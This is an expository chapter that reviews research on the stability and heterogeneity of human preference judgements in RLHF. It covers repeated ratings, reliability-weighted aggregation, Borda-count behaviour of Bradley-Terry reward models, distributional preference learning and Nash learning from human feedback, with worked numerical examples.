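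## Repeated ratings: whether one person's judgements are stable

The five-country survey recorded one choice per person for each prompt, so it could not show whether someone would choose the same answer again a week later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that on many questions people might not, because they had no preference until someone asked. They reanalysed two datasets and found that some people gave the same answer very different scores when they rated it more than once. Their evidence shows that this happens, but not how often, and some of their main figures have simpler explanations.

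### Answering without a settled preference

The argument draws on decades of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to be giving answers without having an opinion, known as non-attitudes, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

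People can also care about a question without having a ready answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that someone may choose gamble A over gamble B and yet put a higher price on B. Someone with a single ranking in mind should favour the same gamble both times. In a 1995 review, Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences while answering, using whatever considerations seem relevant. Wording can change which considerations those are. For example, people respond differently to a 90 per cent survival rate than to a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

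A third problem is that evaluators can understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another easy to act on. In the flatmate example, the evaluator looking for something easy to act on might choose the message that is ready to send, while the one looking for emotional support might choose the longer advice. Each could make the same choice every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding. Developers would need to ask evaluators how they interpret the word, then write a clearer question.

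Non-attitudes distort the reward model most when they follow a pattern. Suppose half of the evaluators have a real preference and choose answer A 90 per cent of the time, while the other half have no opinion. If the second half choose at random, A gets 70 per cent of the votes. The gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, but A still wins. If the second half instead choose the longer answer, B, 90 per cent of the time, the vote is tied and the reward model learns nothing about the first half's preference.

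A rater who reverses her choice between two answers may still have a considered view of them. If she has considered both and likes them equally, she would reverse her choice as often as someone who picks at random.

### One greeting, three scores

In PRISM, the first of the two datasets, evaluators rated answers by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of ratings that the same person gave after nearly identical prompts. Of 683 such pairs, 136 (20 per cent) differed by at least 15 points. In the most extreme case, one evaluator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?"

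The researchers matched pairs by prompt, not by answer, so the 20 per cent figure does not measure how often people changed their minds about the same answer. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, and the same model wrote both answers in only 44 of the 136. In the 71 pairs with different answers, the evaluator may have had good reason to score them differently. The paper does not report how many of the 547 consistent pairs had identical answers, so the rate of inconsistency for identical answers is unknown.

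A later check in the same paper uses the same similarity threshold but includes 43,933 pairs, 55 per cent of them inconsistent. The paper does not explain why there are so many more pairs. One likely reason is that PRISM showed evaluators up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, so the larger set may include many pairs of competing answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 strictest cases by probable cause.

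| Probable cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct explanation of the rules on burying a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

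The table cannot show that 57 per cent of feedback consists of non-attitudes, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. They acknowledge this, and also that they could not observe what the evaluators were thinking. They point out that all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges fell into the first category, but this is largely because they used the type of content to decide the category, on the grounds that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

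The three scores for the greeting have other possible explanations. An evaluator may have judged it against the other answers on the screen, giving it 100 beside poor ones and 10 beside better ones. Like the ratings of the virtual dog, her scores would then vary even if her standard did not. After the opening turn, PRISM also showed two answers from the same model side by side, so some repeated ratings may have been given at the same time. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which may mean that someone left the slider in the middle.

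Inattention could also explain many cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among evaluators who passed attention checks, but they give no separate figures for this group.

### Two wordings of a dangerous request

In the second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers gave them an example of a 0, asking about the weather in Seattle, and of a 100, asking how to traffic children.

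No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. Seven pairs of prompts gave 673 pairs of ratings, of which 240 (36 per cent) differed by at least 15 points. But the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction the researchers expected, so those evaluators had noticed a real difference between the prompts.

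The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test.

| Subject of both prompts | People compared | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

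For the app, individuals often changed their ratings, but the changes went in both directions and left the average almost the same. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and one person's rating went from 100 to 0. The first version of the reactor request was for a way to increase the reaction rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second was for a plan to maximise power while suppressing the automatic shutdown. One would expect a group shift like this if wording shapes people's judgements.

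It could also mean that the evaluators thought the requests were different. A plan to maximise power may sound more like engineering than sabotage. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and nobody independently checked those decisions. The dataset's construction adds to the doubt, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Any similar pair that came from the same original was therefore meant to differ in harmfulness.

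### Consistent evaluators and strict evaluators

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency biases ratings of harm downwards. They split the evaluators at the median inconsistency score, and the more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. Across evaluators, the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65.

The inconsistency score does not use repeated ratings. For each evaluator and each theme, such as self-harm, it divides the variance of her ratings within the theme by the variance expected if the same number of her ratings were picked at random:

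$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of her ratings}}$$

A value near 1 means an evaluator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful evaluator should give them different ratings.

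Suppose one evaluator rates five prompts about self-harm 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and spreads her other ratings in the same way. Her inconsistency is 1. Another evaluator rates the same five prompts 95, 100, 95, 100 and 95. Across the whole dataset, she gives 0 to the tenth of prompts that are clearly harmless and about 97 to the rest. Her five ratings have a variance of 7.5, compared with about 850 for a random set, so her inconsistency is about 0.01. Each evaluator might repeat her own ratings exactly a week later, but the second looks far more consistent. She is also much stricter, averaging 97 on the theme compared with 50. A few evaluators who rate almost everything near the maximum could therefore contribute to the correlation without having more stable preferences than anyone else.

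The paper uses the same score for its most prominent result, that removing the least consistent evaluators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five evaluators and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, but the 11 changes came from removing the more consistent evaluators.

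Many of these verdicts were also easy to change. Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64 per cent to fall in the middle three of 11 harm levels. A verdict on such prompts can flip if a few ratings move from 49 to 51.

Other results from PluriHarms suggest that the ratings do contain stable preferences. Evaluators who had more experience of abuse online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal evaluators tended to give lower ratings. Together, these traits and three psychological measures explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings. But when Li and colleagues adapted AI safety models to individual evaluators, the models predicted those people's ratings significantly better, which would not happen if people answered at random.

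### Repeating comparisons

RLHF mostly uses comparisons, and there is little evidence on how consistently people repeat them. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often reversed their preference if they had first called an answer "slightly better", and were more consistent if they had called it "much better". The researchers used only the "much better" comparisons to test models. The reversals do not show that the evaluators lacked a standard, because evaluators with one fixed standard who made random errors would produce the same pattern.

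In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), evaluators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point. Different evaluators agreed with each other much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha (read in the same way as kappa) of only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Judging similarity is a different task from judging which answer is better, but the result shows why we can't infer from low agreement between people that each person's judgements are unstable.

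### Estimating a true label

Some researchers respond to inconsistent feedback by keeping the shared latent model and estimating how reliable each evaluator is. They build on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating true labels and observers' error rates together. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to preferences in a method called RGPO.

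1. The algorithm estimates the true label for each pair of answers: A is better, B is better, or they are tied.
2. It estimates how often each evaluator votes for A, for B or for a tie when each of these is the true label. This can reveal, for example, that someone calls too many pairs a tie.
3. It estimates the true labels again, giving more influence to evaluators whose votes have been more accurate, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.
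4. It removes the ties and trains the policy on the remaining labels, with less weight on pairs that divide reliable evaluators.

If five equally reliable evaluators split three to two, the pair gets an agreement score of 0.03, compared with 1 for a unanimous vote. But the formula that converts agreement into a training weight never gives a weight below 0.5. With its scaling constant set to 1, the divided pair has a weight of 0.51 and the unanimous pair 0.88. The policy still learns the majority's choice from the divided pair, but less strongly than from the unanimous one.

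Huang and colleagues report that RGPO outperforms widely used methods on alignment benchmarks. They say that the true label is a statistical summary and need not be the one objectively correct answer, but the algorithm still counts departures from it as errors. Suppose every pair contains a shorter answer and a warmer one, and three evaluators always choose the shorter while two always choose the warmer. The votes fit equally well whether the shorter answer is the true label and the two evaluators are always wrong, or the warmer answer is the true label and the other three are always wrong. To choose the first explanation, the algorithm needs a starting point that favours the majority.

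Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, are more explicit about this. They accept that people legitimately disagree, but write that for an algorithm seeking one preference, such disagreements are "functionally equivalent to noise". Their method, LCPO, calculates the probability w that each recorded choice matches the collective preference:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

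η (eta) is the evaluator's estimated reliability, and p is the model's current estimate of the probability that the collective prefers the answer she chose. Suppose an evaluator with a reliability of 0.9 chooses the longer advice about the flatmate, but the model estimates only a 2 per cent chance that the collective prefers it. LCPO then gives her choice a weight, w, of about 0.16 and the opposite choice a weight of about 0.84, so her vote for the longer answer mostly trains the policy to write the shorter one. This is useful if she chose the longer answer by mistake, but not if she meant to choose it.

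Cao and colleagues added LCPO to four existing training methods and tested them on two small language models from 2023 and 2024. LCPO improved results in every case, by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers, and up to 5.4 points on Arena-Hard. The largest gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.0 points when the initial reliability was 0.9, but between 2.4 and 2.9 points with the three other values they tried.

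These tests provide little evidence about human disagreement. The training data did not record who made each choice, so the researchers treated all the choices as coming from one imaginary evaluator. In a separate test of whether LCPO could estimate reliability, they used GPT-4o's choices as the correct ones and added random errors to copies of a dataset. LCPO's estimates tracked the resulting error rates closely, but random errors differ from the choices of someone who consistently has different preferences.

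Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the reward gap by a reliability number that depends on an evaluator's characteristics, such as age or gender. A group that usually prefers the lower-scoring answer gets a negative number, which they interpret as a lack of expertise or even hostile behaviour. Reversing the signs of both the rewards and the reliabilities would leave every prediction the same, so they fix part of the reliability formula in advance to make the two identifiable. Their method also gives confidence intervals for the rewards, which a system can use to avoid choosing an answer whose high score rests on little data. These intervals describe uncertainty about the shared reward, assuming one exists.

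All three methods measure reliability by how well someone's choices fit a shared preference, whereas repeated questions test whether she gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each evaluator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this would give only a rough estimate for an individual. If someone gives the same answer 70 per cent of the time, the margin of error with 20 repeats is about 20 percentage points, so she would be hard to distinguish from someone tossing a coin.

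The same repeats would be much more informative if developers pooled them across evaluators. If nearly all of the 40 people who chose the longer advice about the flatmate chose it again, developers would know that these choices were not random mistakes, and that lowering those people's reliability scores would discard a real preference.

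## The helpfulness and harmlessness data: what one reward model learns from mixed standards

Most reward models learn from pooled judgements with no record of who made each one or what standard they applied. Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset is a useful test case because its evaluators followed two different standards by design. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected it.

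Evaluators held open-ended conversations with a language model and chose between two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer, so that training could favour the other one. Anthropic mostly let evaluators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The dataset contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

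A reward model that learned mainly one standard did much worse than chance at predicting judgements made under the other. The two standards must therefore often favour opposite answers, because the model would have been right about half the time if they were unrelated. When a user asks for help planning a robbery, for example, the helpfulness standard favours a detailed plan and the harmlessness standard favours a refusal. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward models lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on new evaluators who had the same instructions.

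Reward models that learned from both sets of judgements did much better. They favoured helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to the ratio of the two sets. For the initial models in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human judgements of helpfulness only.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is not given to the reward model. In Anthropic's data, this includes the instructions the evaluator was following. It can also include the evaluator's identity, the day or a momentary lapse of attention. The term therefore covers both lasting disagreement and random error.

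A reward model can sometimes infer the hidden context from the prompt. Most prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness task were attempts to provoke harm, so the reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on Anthropic's combined data could identify which standard applied. This probably explains why mixing the two standards worked so well for Anthropic. But a question about telling a flatmate that one is moving out doesn't reveal whether the evaluator wants to avoid an awkward conversation.

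### Ranking answers by Borda count

A reward model that cannot infer the hidden context has to combine conflicting judgements into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of being preferred to the others.

Suppose there are three answers to the flatmate question. A is a short message, ready to send. B recommends talking in person and offers an opening line. C gives the same advice without an opening line. Sixty per cent of evaluators want a message and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 per cent want to talk in person and rank them B, C, A.

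| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60 per cent of evaluators prefer A to B. With equal starting probabilities and a penalty strength of τ = 0.1, the trained policy produces B about 95 per cent of the time.

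The fitted rewards follow the averages for a simple reason.

1. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted chance against every other answer. The fit improves until the answer's average predicted chance equals its average in the data.
2. For A, the fitted rewards predict a 42 per cent chance against B and a 78 per cent chance against C. Both predictions are wrong, but their average is 60 per cent, as in the data.
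3. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance against any given opponent. The order of the rewards must therefore match the order of the averages.

For the last step, each answer also counts as tying with itself, so that all the answers are compared with the same set. This doesn't change their order.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of answer pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It also assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a version in which some answers appear more often than others, and the Borda count becomes an average weighted by those frequencies. They trace the equation behind the result to earlier work by Zermelo and by Bradley and Terry.

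Real reward models do not meet these conditions exactly. A neural network uses the same parameters to score every answer, so changing one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another that every evaluator considers worse, which the Borda count can never do. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the target of Bradley-Terry fitting when evaluators disagree. If they all share one reward and their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, the Borda order is the order of that reward.

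### How the set of answers changes the winner

In the example, A beats each of the other answers in a direct vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can pass over such an option. (There may be no such option, since majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.)

B still has a reasonable claim to win, because nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent of evaluators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broad acceptability, so it tends to pick compromises. Critics object that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

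The influence of C is harder to defend. Every evaluator prefers B to C, so nobody would want the assistant to give C. But if developers leave C out, A beats B with a lead of 0.405. Including C, a worse version of B, makes B the winner even though no evaluator has changed their preferences.

The ranking also depends on how many versions of each answer are included. In this example, B ranks first whenever answers like C make up more than a fifth of the candidates. If a language model writes five versions of A, five of B and one of C, C's share is 9 per cent and the versions of A rank first. If the model adds three more paraphrases of C, the share rises to 29 per cent and the versions of B rank first.

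This matters because language models often paraphrase the same answer many times. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, so adding another barely changes the rewards. Developers still have to choose how to measure similarity. More varied candidates, such as those in the five-country survey, can reveal differences between evaluators, but they can also change which answer wins.

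How developers prepare the judgements can also change the result. Many replace the judgements on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In the example, this makes A the winner, because it wins the majority vote against both B and C. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

### Strength of preference

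To illustrate another problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

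Suppose 80 per cent of users are students from richer families, who each lose 1 point because reading about the grant wastes their time, while the other 20 per cent are poorer students, who each gain 20 points. Including the grant information then benefits users by 3.2 points on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1). But if all users choose the answer that suits them, 80 per cent choose the one without the grant, and its reward is higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. That gap would be the same whether poorer students gained 2 points from the information or 2,000.

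With more than two answers, the Borda count partly reflects strength of preference, because it depends on how many other answers an evaluator places between any two. In the flatmate example, the 40 per cent who prefer B to A place C between the two, while the other 60 per cent place nothing between them. This gives the smaller group more influence over the order of A and B. But the number of answers in between depends on which ones the developers included, so it is a poor measure of how much anyone cares.

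Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average benefit when hidden context adds independent random variation to each answer's value, provided the variation has the same distribution for every answer and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. The grant example does not meet these conditions, because the value of information about the grant varies far more from one student to another than the value of most other content.

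No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Suppose half of the evaluators value B 3 points above A and the other half value it 1 point below, so B is better by 1 point on average. In another population, half value B 1 point above A and the other half value it 3 points below, so B is worse by 1 point on average. If everyone chooses what they prefer, both populations split 50/50 between A and B.

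Numerical ratings preserve more information about how strongly people prefer an answer. If people could report the value of each answer accurately, a model fitted to their ratings would learn the average. But the virtual dog experiment and the repeated ratings in PRISM show how much ratings can vary for reasons other than the answer's value. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as another possible source of information, since the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly she prefers one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

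### The incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the flatmate example, the 60 per cent who want the short message lose if they answer honestly, but they can win by claiming to prefer C to B.

| Answer | Average if everyone is honest | Average if the 60 per cent put C above B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
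| C | 20% | 50% |

A now wins. Only 21 out of 100 evaluators need to do this, because B's average then falls to 59.5 per cent, just below A's. Each of them still says A is best, so checking only their favourite answers would not detect the false reports.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this incentive exists, but not that evaluators have acted on it. To benefit, evaluators would need a good idea of how others will vote and which answers developers will compare. A paid evaluator who sees random pairs and will never use the assistant has little reason to try. An organised group of users might have more to gain if developers train on their feedback.

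### Learning a range of scores

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, it predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution. In the other, it gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. For the normal distribution, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers A to B is

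$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is an answer's mean score, σ is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92 per cent of judgements favour A. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64 per cent. Under this model, a close vote can therefore result from a small difference in quality or from wide variation in how people value the answers.

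To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers used

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance of each answer's scores}}$$

A low value means that the model attributes much of the variation to hidden context.

In Anthropic's data, the prompt reveals which of the two standards applies. They had to hide this for the test, so they asked GPT-3.5 to relabel a randomly chosen half of the comparisons by the opposite standard.

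| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest r² for the mixed data, although neither had been given information about which standard each judgement followed. Mixing the data also made ordinary reward models less accurate at judging helpfulness. In a separate test, a model trained only on helpfulness judgements picked the more helpful answer 72.6 per cent of the time, against 68.2 per cent for one trained on both kinds. In a safety test, scoring answers by the low end of their predicted range made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful ones.

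This is good evidence that DPL can detect two strongly opposed standards, but the researchers created much of the conflict by relabelling. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original evaluator, it agreed with her only 63 per cent of the time, so its labels may also have added random error. The value of r² on its own also means little, because adding 100 to every score for one prompt would change r² without changing any prediction.

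The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the same person judges both answers. In the flatmate example, evaluators differ widely over advice to talk in person, so both B and C should have a wide range of scores. But every evaluator prefers B to C, which is hard for the model to predict if both ranges are wide.

### Fixing the scale of disagreement

Doubling every mean and standard deviation in the formula leaves all the predictions unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute size of the disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two labels to each answer, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold.

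Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of every answer's scores, provided the scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If an answer has an 84 per cent chance of passing the low threshold and a 50 per cent chance of passing the high one, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2. If the chance of passing the low threshold is 98 per cent instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 1.

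They trained reward models on four datasets in which several judges had compared the same answers. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance | Mean and variance with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4% to 82.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9% to 83.8% |

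Predicting the variance made little difference without the threshold labels. With them, the improvement was clear on this benchmark but less consistent on another, PPE-P, where one version trained on MultiPref scored 58.2 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent for the Bradley-Terry model.

The threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models, not from the evaluators. These labels gave the new method information about quality that the other methods lacked, which may account for part of the improvement. The scale of the disagreement therefore also depends partly on an AI system's judgements.

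Fang and colleagues also found that judging answers by the low end of their score range led to better results, as measured by another reward model. This caution can conflict with a minority's interests. In the college example, it would penalise information about the Pell Grant, because students value that information so differently.

### Opposed groups or careless evaluators

Neither a wide range of scores nor a 60/40 split on a single pair of answers shows whether evaluators disagree with each other or answer carelessly. Comparing more pairs can rule out some explanations. Suppose evaluators judge a short, a medium and a long message to the flatmate.

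| Population | Short over medium | Medium over long | Short over long | Favourite of the three (short / medium / long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All share one reward, with a gap of 0.405 at each step | 60% | 60% | 69% | 47% / 32% / 21% |
| 60% always prefer shorter, 40% always prefer longer | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% / 0% / 40% |
| 20% always prefer shorter, 80% choose at random | 60% | 60% | 60% | 47% / 27% / 27% |

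Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two reward gaps of 0.405 add up to 0.81, so a shared reward predicts that 69 per cent of evaluators prefer the short message to the long one. If only 60 per cent do, a shared reward cannot explain the choices. But opposed groups and random choices give the same result for every pair, so if each evaluator makes only one comparison, even unlimited data cannot distinguish the two.

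The population with random choices also fits the version of the shared latent model that Liu and colleagues describe, if the 20 per cent are highly reliable and the 80 per cent have zero reliability. So a developer could take the same data as evidence of either one standard with many careless evaluators or two groups that want different things.

Asking evaluators to choose their favourite of the three messages would distinguish these cases. No evaluators would choose the medium message if they were split into the opposed groups, but about 27 per cent would if most answered at random.

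Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, make this point more generally. They assume that an evaluator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as brevity and warmth, and that each evaluator has her own weights. They aim to learn how those weights are distributed across the population.

They show that one choice between two answers per evaluator is not enough to identify what evaluators disagree about. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite, every comparison splits 50/50, whatever the weights are. A population divided over brevity would therefore look the same as one divided over warmth.

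One choice among three answers from each evaluator can be enough to identify the distribution of weights. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from a 2012 economics paper by Fox and colleagues. It assumes unlimited evaluators, whose chance of choosing an answer is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. This rule extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. The result holds under four conditions.

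- Very large weights are rare enough. Formally, if m_l is the average of the length of the weight vector raised to the power l, then every m_l is finite and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over l = 1, 2, 3 and so on is infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The features of each answer vary over an open set that includes zero, so they can change by small amounts in every direction.
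- The evaluators' weights are independent of the features of the answers they see.
- Each evaluator chooses from at least three answers.

Evaluators do not have to rank all three answers, since naming the best one is enough.

Ordinary preference data may not meet these conditions. The five-country survey found that separately written answers often expressed similar values, so their features may vary too little. In Anthropic's data, evaluators wrote their own prompts, so the answers they saw probably depended on their interests. The theorem also does not specify how many evaluators are needed.

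Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated evaluators with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each evaluator made one choice, and an algorithm sorted the evaluators into types and trained a model for each type. When evaluators chose among three options, the best model for each of the opposed personalities predicted 58.4 per cent of that personality's preferences, compared with 51.5 and 55.0 per cent when they chose between two. For the remaining personality, two options worked slightly better than three, at 65.1 per cent against 63.4. Models trained with the true personalities reached between 71 and 77 per cent, so choosing among three options recovered only part of the difference.

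Developers can also ask each evaluator for more than one comparison. Chidambaram and colleagues show that many varied comparisons can reveal one person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. Learning how weights are distributed across the population requires far fewer comparisons from each person, and Halpern and colleagues report that two per evaluator can be enough under mild conditions.

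A second comparison helps distinguish opposed groups from random choices. Suppose each evaluator compares the short message with the medium one, then the medium one with the long one. In the opposed groups, each evaluator chooses the shorter message both times or the longer one both times. If 80 per cent of evaluators choose at random, half of them, or 40 per cent of all evaluators, choose the shorter message once and the longer one once. Developers can see this difference only if the dataset records which choices came from the same person.

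## Nash learning: training on preferences without a reward function

Bradley-Terry fitting can rank answers in an order that most evaluators reject. In the earlier flatmate example, a different reward function would have avoided this, but some sets of preferences do not fit any reward function. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposes training a policy without a reward function, using estimates of how often people prefer one answer to another.

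### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose the three possible answers to the flatmate question are now a short message (A), advice on talking in person (B) and a checklist of what the lease requires (C), and that evaluators fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. Each evaluator has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when developers pool the evaluators' judgements.

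No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-to-one majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50/50 split for every pair. With equal rewards, training leaves the policy at its starting probabilities.

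A slight imbalance between the groups can then make the trained policy give one response almost every time. If group 1 grows to 36 per cent and the others shrink to 32 per cent each, the fitted reward for A is about 0.05 higher than for B, and the reward for B is about 0.05 higher than for C. With equal starting probabilities and a very weak penalty (τ = 0.01), the policy gives A more than 99 per cent of the time, although 64 per cent of evaluators prefer C to A.

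### A game between two policies

Nash learning replaces the reward with a contest.

1. Developers train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. It learns from ordinary comparisons but does not have to give each answer a score, so it can represent a cycle.
2. Two policies each write an answer to the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is the average chance that people prefer its answer.
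3. Developers look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. Both players have the same options, so the solution wins at least half the time against any opponent. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which is called a Nash equilibrium. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues considered this goal for learning from human feedback before Munos and colleagues did.

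In the example with equal groups, a policy that always gives A is a poor choice because one that always gives C beats it two times in three. A mixed policy that gives each answer a third of the time is harder to beat. The table shows how often people prefer the mixed policy's answer, counting two identical answers as a tie.

| Opponent always gives | When the mixed policy gives A | When it gives B | When it gives C | Average |
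|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
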